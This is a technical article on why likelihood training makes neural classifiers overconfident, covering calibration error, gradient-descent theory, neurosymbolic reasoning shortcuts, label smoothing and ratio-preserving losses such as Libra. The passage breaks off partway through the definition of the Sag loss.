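# Why likelihood training makes neural classifiers overconfident, and uniform targets as a remedy

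## Classifiers, likelihood and labels that several answers satisfy

A neural classifier is a neural network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list. Engineers usually train it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its weights in many small steps to make the training labels as probable as possible under its predictions. Classifiers trained this way tend to be overconfident, putting nearly all the probability on one answer more often than their accuracy warrants. This happens even when the training label fits several answers equally well and nothing in the data favours one of them.

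Researchers disagree about why likelihood training makes neural classifiers overconfident. Some blame the gradient of the loss, others the assumption that the network's outputs are independent of one another, and others supervision that provides too little information. One proposed remedy trains the network to spread probability evenly over all the answers that fit the label. The terms used in the debate come partly from statistics and partly from a branch of AI that combines neural networks with logic.

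### From logits to likelihood

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number for each answer, the answer's logit. Logits can take any value, so a further function has to turn them into probabilities. For m answers with logits z_1, …, z_m, that function is usually the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m))

Softmax probabilities are positive and sum to 1, so raising one logit lowers the probability of every other answer. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the ranking but raises the top probability to 0.87. A yes-or-no question needs only one logit z, which the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts into the probability of "yes".

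If the label of a training example is answer y, the negative log-likelihood of that example is −log p_y, and training minimises the total over the data. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the labelled answer gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that the expected loss is lowest exactly when the predictions equal the true conditional probabilities. A classifier would therefore learn correct probabilities if it had unlimited data, complete labels, a flexible enough architecture and an optimiser that finds the minimum, so overconfidence has to come from the failure of at least one of these conditions.

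Two further quantities describe how probability is spread. The entropy of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i, is 0 when one answer has everything and reaches its maximum, log m, when all m answers have 1/m each. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a prediction p lies from a target q:

KL(q||p) = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions agree. Its value depends on the order of the arguments. For q = (0.5, 0.5) and p = (0.9, 0.1), KL(q||p) is 0.51 and KL(p||q) is 0.37. As p moves further towards (1, 0), KL(q||p) grows without limit, while KL(p||q) never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. When the target puts everything on one label, KL(q||p) reduces to −log p_y, the negative log-likelihood. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the usual classification loss works just as well when the target is a whole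 distribution over labels, and the remedy above relies on that.

### Measuring overconfidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability of its top answer. The classifier is calibrated if confidence matches accuracy at every level, so that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 are correct. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts n predictions into bins of equal width by confidence, finds the accuracy acc_b and the mean confidence conf_b in each bin b, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number n_b of predictions in it:

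ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here is an invented example with 100 predictions and three bins.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 |

The ECE is 0.13, and nearly all of it comes from overconfidence in the top bin.

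ECE has known defects. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes a model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 for every picture in a collection that is 70% cats. Its ECE is 0, though it cannot distinguish cats from dogs. ECE also changes with the number of bins. Finally, it uses only the top probability, which matters for what follows. It treats (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) alike, and can miss differences in how a model divides the remaining probability among the other answers.

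### One label, several answers

So far each label has named a single answer. In partial-label learning, each training example has a set of candidate labels, and exactly one of them is true, but we don't know which. Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, distinguish this from disjunctive supervision, where any label in the set is acceptable. In their example, a model searches for a safe path from A to B. If only one path is safe and the training data give a list that contains it, the task is partial-label learning. If several paths are safe and the model needs to find any one of them, the supervision is disjunctive. Their main application is disjunctive, because a network proposes rules for deriving facts in a database and several rules may derive the same facts.

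Partial-label learning and disjunctive supervision can use identical training data, but they define success differently. Partial-label learning needs the true answers for the test examples, whereas under disjunctive supervision any prediction inside the set counts as correct.

In either setting, let the consistent set Y be all the answers that satisfy the observed label, and let k be the number of its members. The total probability that the model gives to the set is

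S = Σ p_i, summed over the answers i in Y

and likelihood training minimises −log S. This loss depends on S and on nothing else. With k = 3, a model that puts everything on one acceptable answer has S = 1 and a loss of 0, and so does a model that gives each of them a third. The value of the loss therefore offers no reward for certainty within the set. If training produces certainty all the same, the reason must lie in the path that training takes, in the form of the model or in the other training examples.

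This situation is common in neurosymbolic prediction. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a neurosymbolic predictor has two parts. A neural network predicts concepts, which are hidden symbols such as the digit in an image, and a fixed logical program turns the concepts into a label. Annotating every concept is expensive, so developers usually train the system with labels only for the program's output. In a standard benchmark, the input is a pair of handwritten digit images from the MNIST dataset and the label is the sum of the two digits. A sum of 0 fits only the pair (0,0), but a sum of 10 fits nine pairs, from (1,9) to (9,1), and S is the total probability that the network gives to those nine.

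In this field, −log S is called semantic loss. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) prove in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that neurosymbolic classification with this loss is a special case of disjunctive supervision. Their aims often differ, however. Two images with the sum 10 show one particular pair of digits, and a user who cares about the concepts wants that pair. In this respect the task is closer to partial-label learning.

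An independent model predicts probabilities for each concept separately and multiplies them to get the probability of a combination. For two digit images, it outputs ten numbers per image. A joint model uses one softmax to give each of the hundred digit pairs its own probability. With n yes-or-no concepts, an independent model needs n numbers and a joint model needs 2^n, which is why most neurosymbolic systems assume independence.

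### Traffic Lights and XOR MNIST

Much of the argument relies on two small problems. One is Traffic Lights, from *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024). Its rule is that a red light and a green light must not both be on. Faronius and Dos Martires turned it into an experiment with MNIST images, where a handwritten 1 means a light is on and a 0 means it is off. The label is 1 if at most one light is on.

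XOR MNIST appears in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025). The input is again two images, each of a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if the digits differ.

| Problem | Label | Consistent set | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Lights | 1 (at most one on) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | 3 |
| Traffic Lights | 0 (both on) | (1,1) | 1 |
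| XOR MNIST | 1 (digits differ) | (0,1), (1,0) | 2 |
| XOR MNIST | 0 (digits equal) | (0,0), (1,1) | 2 |

The problems look similar, but the labels in Traffic Lights give more information about the individual digits than those in XOR MNIST. In Traffic Lights, an example with label 0 must be a pair of ones. A network that classifies each image separately can learn from such examples what a 1 looks like, and can then work out which image in a mixed pair is the 0. It can't learn which digit is which from the labels in XOR MNIST, because swapping all the 0s and 1s leaves every label the same, however many examples there are.

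### Three phenomena under one name

Van Krieken and colleagues (2024) describe neurosymbolic methods as "biased towards deterministic solutions" but do not formally define the phrase. Faronius and Dos Martires call a loss function and a parametrised distribution p_t, taken together, deterministically biased if p_t(x) tends to 0 or 1 as the number t of gradient updates grows. This definition also covers a classifier that becomes certain about clear pictures of cats, where certainty is justified. It is more useful to define deterministic bias narrowly, as the tendency of training to drive predicted probabilities to 0 or 1 when the evidence does not justify it. At least three different phenomena fit this narrower definition.

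A network can become overconfident even when each input has only one correct label (k = 1). Guo and colleagues observe that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the negative log-likelihood further only by becoming more confident. On new inputs, its accuracy does not rise as much as its confidence.

Winner-take-all can occur only when there are at least two acceptable answers. Under the loss −log S with a softmax, the acceptable answer with the highest initial probability ends up with all the probability, as Zombori and colleagues prove for a simple network. The model can represent an even spread across the acceptable answers, but gradient descent moves it away from one.

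Some models cannot represent the even spread. For example, suppose an independent model on XOR MNIST is given two images whose digits differ. To divide its probability equally between (0,1) and (1,0), it has to give each image a probability of 0.5 of being a 1. It then multiplies these probabilities, so each of the four combinations gets 0.25, including the two forbidden ones, and S drops to 0.5. The model can reach S = 1 only by putting all its probability on one of the two allowed pairs. A different loss function may prevent winner-take-all in other models, but no loss function can make this one represent the even spread.

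### Right labels, wrong concepts

Unjustified certainty does the most harm when a network is certain of the wrong concepts but still predicts the right labels. A reasoning shortcut is a wrong mapping from inputs to concepts that yields every correct label. Formally, let β be the program and let α be a function that maps each true combination of concepts c to a possibly different one. If β(α(c)) = β(c) for every combination that occurs in the data, and α changes at least one of them, α is a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a training set contains only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that maps the image of a 4 to 3, a 5 to 6, a 3 to 1 and a 2 to 4 gets both sums right but all four digits wrong.

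In XOR MNIST, the shortcut is to swap 0 and 1. Van Krieken and colleagues trained an independent model on the problem 20 times. All 20 runs learned to predict the label, but 11 of them swapped the digits. Average concept accuracy was therefore 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 51 points. The ECE on the concepts was 55 per cent because the swapped runs' predictions had almost total confidence and were almost always wrong.

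On larger tasks, too, predictors can score much higher for labels than for concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained predictors on digit sums using only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. With the semantic loss, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, here out of 100) was 99.3 for the labels and 0.2 for the concepts. On BDD-OIA, which contains real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts, a predictor trained on labels alone scored 71.4 for the labels and 39.4 for the concepts. Training directly on the concepts raised the concept score to 60.3, so the difficulty of the images explains only part of the shortfall.

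Shortcuts don't matter to a user who needs only the label on data like the training data, as Marconato and colleagues say in their 2026 overview. They also concede that it is hard to gauge how common shortcuts are in real applications. Shortcuts cause problems when someone reuses the concepts. Their example is a driving system whose network outputs "red light" when a pedestrian is in view. Under the rule "stop for pedestrians and red lights", the car behaves perfectly. If the same network were installed in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on with people in the road. Even in the original car, the network's explanations are wrong because it reports a red light where there is none, and a formal check that the car always stops for pedestrians would test the wrong concept.

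Even when the labels do not reveal a model's error, the model can avoid false certainty. The confusion set of an input contains the concept combinations that the labels and the program do not distinguish for that input. A model is shortcut-aware if it spreads its probability over this set instead of picking one member. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) takes the uniform distribution over the confusion set as the ideal. The confusion set can be smaller than the consistent set. For a network that classifies each image separately, the two sets are the same in XOR MNIST, where (0,1) and (1,0) always remain possible for a pair of different digits. In Traffic Lights, the label 1 allows three combinations, but the examples with label 0 determine what each digit looks like, so only the true combination remains.

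## Why confidence keeps rising when each input has one correct label

A neural classifier's confidence tends to exceed its accuracy even when every training example has exactly one correct label. This happens partly because of the gradient of the loss, which determines how each training step changes the logits.

### A gradient that never reaches zero

Let q_i be 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for every other answer. The derivative of the loss −log p_y with respect to the logit z_i is

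p_i − q_i

or prediction minus target. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the labelled answer's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability. Finite logits never give a softmax probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the steps get smaller but never stop.

With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters. A positive gap means that the labelled class is ahead.

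| Logit gap | Probability of the labelled class | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 |

Doubling all the logits doubles every gap between them. If the classifier gets every training example right, this lowers the loss on each one, and doubling again lowers it further. If it gets some wrong, widening the gaps eventually raises the average loss. Suppose that every gap is 2 and that the classifier gets 10% of the training examples wrong. The average loss is then 0.33, and doubling the gaps raises it to 0.42, because the loss rises more on the few mistakes than it falls on the many correct answers. The average loss is lowest when every gap is log 9, about 2.2, which gives a confidence of 0.9, equal to the accuracy.

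### Separable data

A data set is linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every example in it right. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes in that case. Take two classes with labels y_n = +1 or −1, inputs x_n, and a classifier whose logit is w·x. For the logistic loss (the two-class negative log-likelihood), any starting point and a small enough fixed step size, the weights after t steps are

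w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest vector for which y_n ŵ·x_n ≥ 1 for every n. Its decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, so w(t) grows without limit in length while its direction approaches that of ŵ.

Because of the shape of the loss, an example's contribution to the gradient late in training shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, so the nearest examples dominate the sum and determine the direction of the weights. For those examples y_n ŵ·x_n equals 1, so their logits grow like log t and the probability left for the other class shrinks roughly like 1/t. Training for ten times as long cuts that probability to about a tenth of its value, whether or not the label is correct.

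The theorem covers linear classifiers without regularisation. Soudry and colleagues extend it to the softmax with several classes, but to deep networks only in special cases, such as training one layer while the others stay fixed. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Savarese and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to linear networks of any depth and shows that it fails for losses whose tails fall off too slowly. In one of Soudry and colleagues' experiments, training with the optimiser Adam led to weights with a different direction. For overconfidence, though, the length of the weight vector matters more than its direction, and the length grows under weaker assumptions. On separable data no finite weights make the gradient zero, so gradient descent can't converge to finite weights.

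A practical consequence is that the loss on new data can rise while accuracy improves. If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as log t. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Epoch | Norm of the weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
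|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

By the end of training, the network made fewer mistakes than at epoch 50, but its validation loss had more than doubled because it was much more confident in its remaining mistakes.

### Calibration in 2017 and since

Guo and colleagues made overconfidence a standard topic in 2017. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the small five-layer network LeNet had an ECE of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer ResNet had 16.53%. The ECE was between 4 and 10% on most of their image and text data sets. Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider, and better as they increased weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. It kept improving even when they increased weight decay beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim to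 have shown causes, but we would expect this pattern if growing weights produce the overconfidence. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting the negative log-likelihood.

Those figures no longer describe the best image classifiers. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared several generations of networks on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, and found that the recent ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, against 81.8% and 3.8% for an older Vision Transformer. The study did not isolate the cause, which could be the architecture, the large pretraining data sets, or heavy regularisation and data augmentation. The results do not contradict the separable-data theorem, which assumes unregularised training that continues indefinitely,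 but they do show that large networks need not be overconfident.

The results on unfamiliar data are mixed. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet pictures with noise, blur or fog, confidence rose relative to accuracy in every network. Older networks became extremely overconfident, but recent ones came closer to calibration because they had started out underconfident. The recent networks lost this advantage after fine-tuning on a small medical data set, and their calibration error on corrupted images of skin lesions rose along with their classification error. Hekler and colleagues therefore attribute the robustness on ImageNet to extensive pretraining on similar pictures rather than to the architecture.

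Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods for estimating uncertainty on synthetic two-class problems where they knew the true probabilities. All six were reasonably calibrated on ordinary test data, but none of the four based on neural networks became reliably less certain far from the training data. They stress that three synthetic data sets are limited evidence, but a linear classifier shows why we should expect the problem. Its logit is w·x, so doubling x doubles the logit, and confidence rises even in regions with no training data.

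### The loss or the data

It would be easy to conclude that the negative log-likelihood is a bad loss. The main reply is that its optimum is exactly right. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, give the standard definition: a loss is *proper* if predicting the true distribution minimises its expected value, and *strictly proper* if no other prediction does as well. Suppose the true probabilities of the answers for some input are q. The expected loss of a prediction p is

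−Σ q_i log p_i = H(q) + KL(q||p)

Only the KL term in the expected negative log-likelihood depends on the prediction, and it is zero only when the prediction matches the true probabilities, so the loss is strictly proper. If 70% of the pictures of a certain kind show cats, predicting "cat" with probability 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.61, while the overconfident predictions 0.9 and 0.99 give 0.76 and 1.39.

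Averaged over the true distribution of labels, the gradient (prediction minus target) is p_i − q_i, where q_i is the true probability of label i, and it reaches zero at the calibrated prediction. It doesn't reach zero in training because the training set is a finite sample. In a large space of images, nearly every input occurs once, with one label, so the observed frequency of that label is 1. Grefsrud and colleagues work through the simplest case, a single observation of class 1. Maximum likelihood estimates the probability of class 1 as 1, with no remaining uncertainty, whereas a Bayesian estimate with a flat prior is 2/3. A network flexible enough to treat each training example separately can approach the maximum-likelihood answer for all of them, given enough passes through the data.

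Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove this for a linear classifier with more parameters than training examples, on data whose labels are partly random. No classifier could be right every time on new data, yet the training set is almost surely separable. If gradient descent stops at a suitable time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. If it runs to convergence, the calibration error stays above a positive constant and the expected loss on new data goes to infinity. Only the length of training differs between the two cases. The suitable stopping time depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem doesn't tell practitioners when to stop. Wu and colleagues also show that stopping early keeps the weights close, in size and direction,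 to those that a penalty on their squared length would produce, which fits Guo and colleagues' observations about weight decay.

Practitioners usually stop training when validation loss is lowest. Berta and colleagues split the expected loss into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the probabilities, and it measures how well the classifier tells the classes apart. In their experiments, the two errors reached their minima at different times, and neither was at its minimum when validation loss was lowest. They recommend training until refinement error is lowest and then correcting calibration.

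Gradient descent keeps enlarging the logits as long as the training labels agree with the predictions. It stops at the right level of confidence only if the training labels disagree with the predictions as often as the labels on new data would.

### Language models trained by likelihood

This account implies that likelihood training should produce calibrated models when data are abundant and each example is used about once. In a single pass, every example is new when training reaches it, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient on the true distribution. Large language models come close to this condition. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text by minimizing the negative log-likelihood.

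In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each trivia or mathematics question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models (those with only pretraining), including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence.

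Their explanation relies on the loss being proper. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. Lowering the probability of its favourite answer to those questions would reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence is calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume that pretraining finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn, and support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments. An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. Step-by-step reasoning breaks this condition, and base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were indeed miscalibrated, but they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it less often than its accuracy warranted.

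Further training often worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found many instruction-tuned models overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version trained by direct preference optimisation, which rewards preferred answers and does not use a proper loss, was much worse calibrated than both the base model and a version fine-tuned by likelihood on example answers. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that fine-tuning by likelihood can also degrade calibration, probably because, as Berta and colleagues note, fine-tuning usually goes back to repeated passes over the same data.

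### Temperature scaling, label smoothing and the confidence penalty

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained classifier's confidence by dividing all its logits by a single number T, the temperature. Engineers choose the T that gives the highest likelihood on held-out examples. The classifier gets some of these wrong, so overconfidence lowers their likelihood, which doesn't happen on a training set it fits perfectly. With T = 2, a logit gap of 4 becomes 2 and a confidence of 0.982 becomes 0.881. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does too. For Guo and colleagues' ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. It can also correct underconfidence, with T below 1, and Hekler and colleagues used it to cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%. But the chosen temperature suits only data like the held-out examples. On the most heavily corrupted pictures,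 temperature scaling raised the ECE of another recent network, EVA, by 3.4 points.

A single temperature for all answers cannot undo an arbitrary preference among acceptable ones. Suppose two acceptable answers have logits 6 and 2 and an excluded answer has logit 0. Their probabilities are 0.98, 0.018 and 0.002. Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 changes them to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the excluded answer gains probability along with the less likely acceptable one.

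Label smoothing changes the training target instead. For m classes and a small number ε, the labelled class gets a target of 1 − ε + ε/m and every other class gets ε/m. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Prediction minus target now reaches zero at a finite logit gap, log 91 or about 4.5, so the logits have no reason to grow further. As *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) sets out, the resulting loss is equivalent to

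−log p_y + (ε / (1 − ε)) × KL(u_m||p)

where u_m is the uniform distribution over all m classes.

The confidence penalty uses the same divergence as label smoothing but with its arguments reversed, as Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) point out in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*. Since KL(p||u_m) equals log m − H(p), adding β × KL(p||u_m) to the loss is the same as subtracting β × H(p), up to a constant. Only KL(u_m||p) grows without limit as a class's probability approaches zero, so label smoothing restrains confidence more strongly. With two classes and a weight of 0.1 on the divergence, confidence stops rising at 0.955 under label smoothing and at 0.99995 under the confidence penalty.

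The confidence penalty and label smoothing don't help in every case. According to *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019), the confidence penalty gave a small improvement on MNIST and none on the harder CIFAR-10. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* finds that label smoothing helps preserve calibration during fine-tuning, except in models with a large vocabulary and small internal layers, which do not easily become overconfident anyway.

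Both methods also pull predictions towards the uniform distribution over *all* classes. This is a reasonable hedge when each input has one correct label, since any class might be the right one for a new input. It fits poorly when a label allows several answers and rules out the rest. For example, if the label says that two digits sum to 10, only 9 of the 100 digit pairs are possible, so a uniform distribution over all pairs puts 91% of its probability on impossible answers. A uniform target over only the 9 possible pairs would avoid this.

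## The view that likelihood and softmax favour whichever answer starts ahead

When a label allows several answers, likelihood training moves a softmax classifier towards certainty about one of them, even with only one training example. Zombori and colleagues (final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2024) trace this to how the softmax passes the gradient of −log S to the logits. The gradient raises each acceptable answer's logit in proportion to the probability that answer already has, so a small random lead at the start of training grows into a large one.

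### How a lead grows

The loss itself contains no preference. Its derivative with respect to the probability p_j is −1/S for every acceptable answer. The preference comes from the softmax. Raising the logit of an acceptable answer j raises S at the rate p_j(1 − S), and raising the logit of an excluded answer lowers S at the rate p_j S. Dividing by S gives the change in each logit in one step of gradient descent with step size λ:

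acceptable answer: + λ p_j (1 − S) / S

excluded answer: − λ p_j

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for any acceptable answer has the same feature, since the push there is p_j(1 − S).

Suppose the logits themselves are the parameters, λ is 1, and A and B are acceptable but C is not. With the starting probabilities below, S is 0.30 and (1 − S)/S is 2.33.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
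| Change in logit | +0.583 | +0.117 | −0.700 |
| Probability after the step | 0.526 | 0.066 | 0.408 |

The ratio of A to B rises from 5 to about 8. B gains a little on this step because C loses so much, but on the next step the ratio rises to about 11 and B falls to 0.063.

This gradient is also prediction minus target, where the target is p_j/S for an acceptable answer and 0 for an excluded one. p_j/S is the model's current estimate of the probability that answer j is right, given that the right answer is in the set. If the estimate is based on evidence from other examples, this is Bayes' rule and a sensible target. At the start of training, however, the estimate comes from random initial weights, and the update uses it in the same way.

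### The winner-take-all theorem

After one step, the ratio of two acceptable answers m and n equals the old ratio times

exp(λ (p_m − p_n)(1 − S) / S)

Since S is less than 1, this factor exceeds 1 exactly when m is ahead of n. Zombori and colleagues use this to prove a theorem about softmax regression, where the logits are linear in the input, trained by gradient descent on −log S with one data point. In the limit, the acceptable answer with the highest initial probability has probability 1. If several acceptable answers tie for highest, each gets an equal share of the probability, but random initial weights practically never produce a tie.

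The proof has three steps. First, the gradient is never zero while the logits are finite, so some logit must rise or fall without limit. Second, the changes in the logits sum to zero at every step and excluded logits only fall, so some acceptable logit must go to plus infinity. Third, if the leader starts c times as probable as a rival, its logit gains at least c times as much as the rival's at every step. The gap between the two therefore grows without limit, and the rival's probability goes to zero.

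The theorem does not cover networks with hidden layers, because their answers share weights and a change that raises one logit also moves others. Zombori and colleagues still found much the same behaviour in experiments with a network of ten hidden layers, where training on −log S ended at either A or B. Faronius and Dos Martires reproduced the effect in a convolutional network on Traffic Lights. The theorem also does not cover other optimisers, functions other than the softmax, or many training examples that affect one another.

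### A slow collapse

The factor 1 − S shrinks the push as S approaches 1, so the model can satisfy the label long before the winner has taken everything. For three answers, two of them acceptable, we can calculate how far the collapse has gone at any stage. Let r be the ratio of the leader to its rival. With very small steps, log r and log(S/(1 − S)) both grow at rates proportional to 1 − S. Dividing one rate by the other removes time from the equation, and integrating gives

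S / (1 − S) = K (r − 1)³ (r + 1) / r²

where the constant K depends on the starting point. The table follows the rival's share of S from two starting points, both with S = 0.30.

| S | Loss | Rival's share, starting from 0.25 and 0.05 | Rival's share, starting from 0.17 and 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.204 | 17% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 5% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.5% | 9% |

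Late in training, 1 − S shrinks like 1/t and r grows like the square root of t. Ten times as many steps therefore cut the excluded answer's probability to about a tenth, but the rival's only to about a third. If training stops early, the rival still has some of the probability, and someone who measures the model at S = 0.99 might conclude that no collapse is under way. This split is no more justified than the final certainty, because the initial weights determine which answer gets the larger share.

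### A loss that preserves the ratios

Zombori and colleagues propose that a gradient step on one example should leave the ratios among its acceptable answers unchanged. They call this the probability-ratio-preserving property. In softmax regression, a loss has it exactly when every acceptable logit gets the same push. Their Libra loss does this:

Libra = log(1 − S) − (1/k) Σ log p_i, summed over the answers i in Y

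Gradient descent on the second term adds 1/k − p_j to each acceptable logit, and descent on log(1 − S) adds p_j, so each acceptable logit rises by 1/k whatever the current probabilities are. For an excluded answer, the two changes add up to −p_j/(1 − S), so the excluded logits together fall by 1. In the earlier example, one step of size 1 adds 0.5 to each of the logits of A and B and subtracts 1 from that of C. The probabilities become 0.548, 0.110 and 0.342, and A is still five times as probable as B.

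A uniqueness theorem covers continuously differentiable losses that depend only on the probabilities of the acceptable answers and do not change when the answers are reordered. Any such loss that preserves the ratios in softmax regression must be a function of the Libra loss and k.

Libra also drives S towards 1 much faster. From three starting points with S = 0.30, softmax regression on −log S needed between 8,374 and 9,906 steps to bring the excluded answer below 0.0001. Libra needed 14 from each point at the same learning rate. With two acceptable answers and one excluded, every Libra step of size 1 adds 1.5 to log(S/(1 − S)), so the required rise of about 10 takes 7 steps of size 1 or 14 of size 0.5. Under −log S the steps keep getting smaller. Most of the extra steps go into removing the last fraction of a per cent of the excluded answer's probability, which few applications need.

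Zombori (2025) points out in the lecture slides *Learning from Constraints* that the ratios are only approximately constant in networks with hidden layers. In the network with ten hidden layers, the answer that started ahead grew only moderately faster than the other, and only at the very end of training.

The second term of Libra is, up to the constant log k, the uniform-KL loss, KL(u||p), where u is the uniform distribution over the consistent set. On its own, this term pulls the acceptable answers towards equal probabilities from any starting point. Libra's other term, log(1 − S), exactly cancels this pull, so training with Libra neither enlarges nor removes an arbitrary initial preference. A model that starts with a ratio of 5 to 1 between two acceptable answers keeps that ratio unless other examples change it.

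### Libra's own overconfidence

As S approaches 1, log(1 − S) falls without limit, so Libra has no minimum. This matters even with a single label per example. For k = 1, Libra is log((1 − p_y)/p_y), which in a two-class problem is minus the gap between the logits. In the earlier example where 70% of the pictures show cats, the expected loss of predicting "cat" with probability p is

0.7 log((1 − p)/p) + 0.3 log(p/(1 − p)) = 0.4 log((1 − p)/p)

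which keeps falling as p goes to 1. Libra is therefore not a proper loss, and it cures overconfidence among the acceptable answers at the price of more overconfidence that the answer is in the set at all.

Zombori and colleagues ran into a related difficulty on photographs, where Libra overfitted easily and needed careful early stopping. They solved it by multiplying the loss by 1 − S, and used this weighted version in all their later experiments. If we treat the weight as a constant within each step, as they do with the weights in other losses, the loss pushes each acceptable logit up by (1 − S)/k and each excluded logit down by p_j. For k = 1, this is exactly the gradient of the negative log-likelihood. Weighted Libra and −log S both add a total of 1 − S to the acceptable logits. They differ only in that weighted Libra divides this total equally, while −log S divides it in proportion to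 current probability.

The experiments also use two other losses. The uniform loss, −Σ log p_i over the acceptable answers, is k times the uniform-KL loss plus a constant. The meritocratic loss gives each acceptable answer a target proportional to p_i^β. It has the same gradient as −log S when β = 1 and the same minimum as the uniform loss when β = 0. The table shows one step of size 1 from the probabilities (0.25, 0.05, 0.70), with the uniform loss divided by k to put it on the same scale.

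| Loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log S | +0.58 | +0.12 | −0.70 |
| Meritocratic, β = 0.5 | +0.44 | +0.26 | −0.70 |
| Uniform | +0.25 | +0.45 | −0.70 |
| Libra | +0.50 | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Weighted Libra | +0.35 | +0.35 | −0.70 |

Zombori and colleagues also looked for a loss that preserves the ratios among the excluded answers. This gives the Sagittarius or Sag loss, with m the number of all answers:

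Sag = (1/(m − k)) Σ log p_i over excluded answers − (1/k) Σ log p_i over acceptable answers

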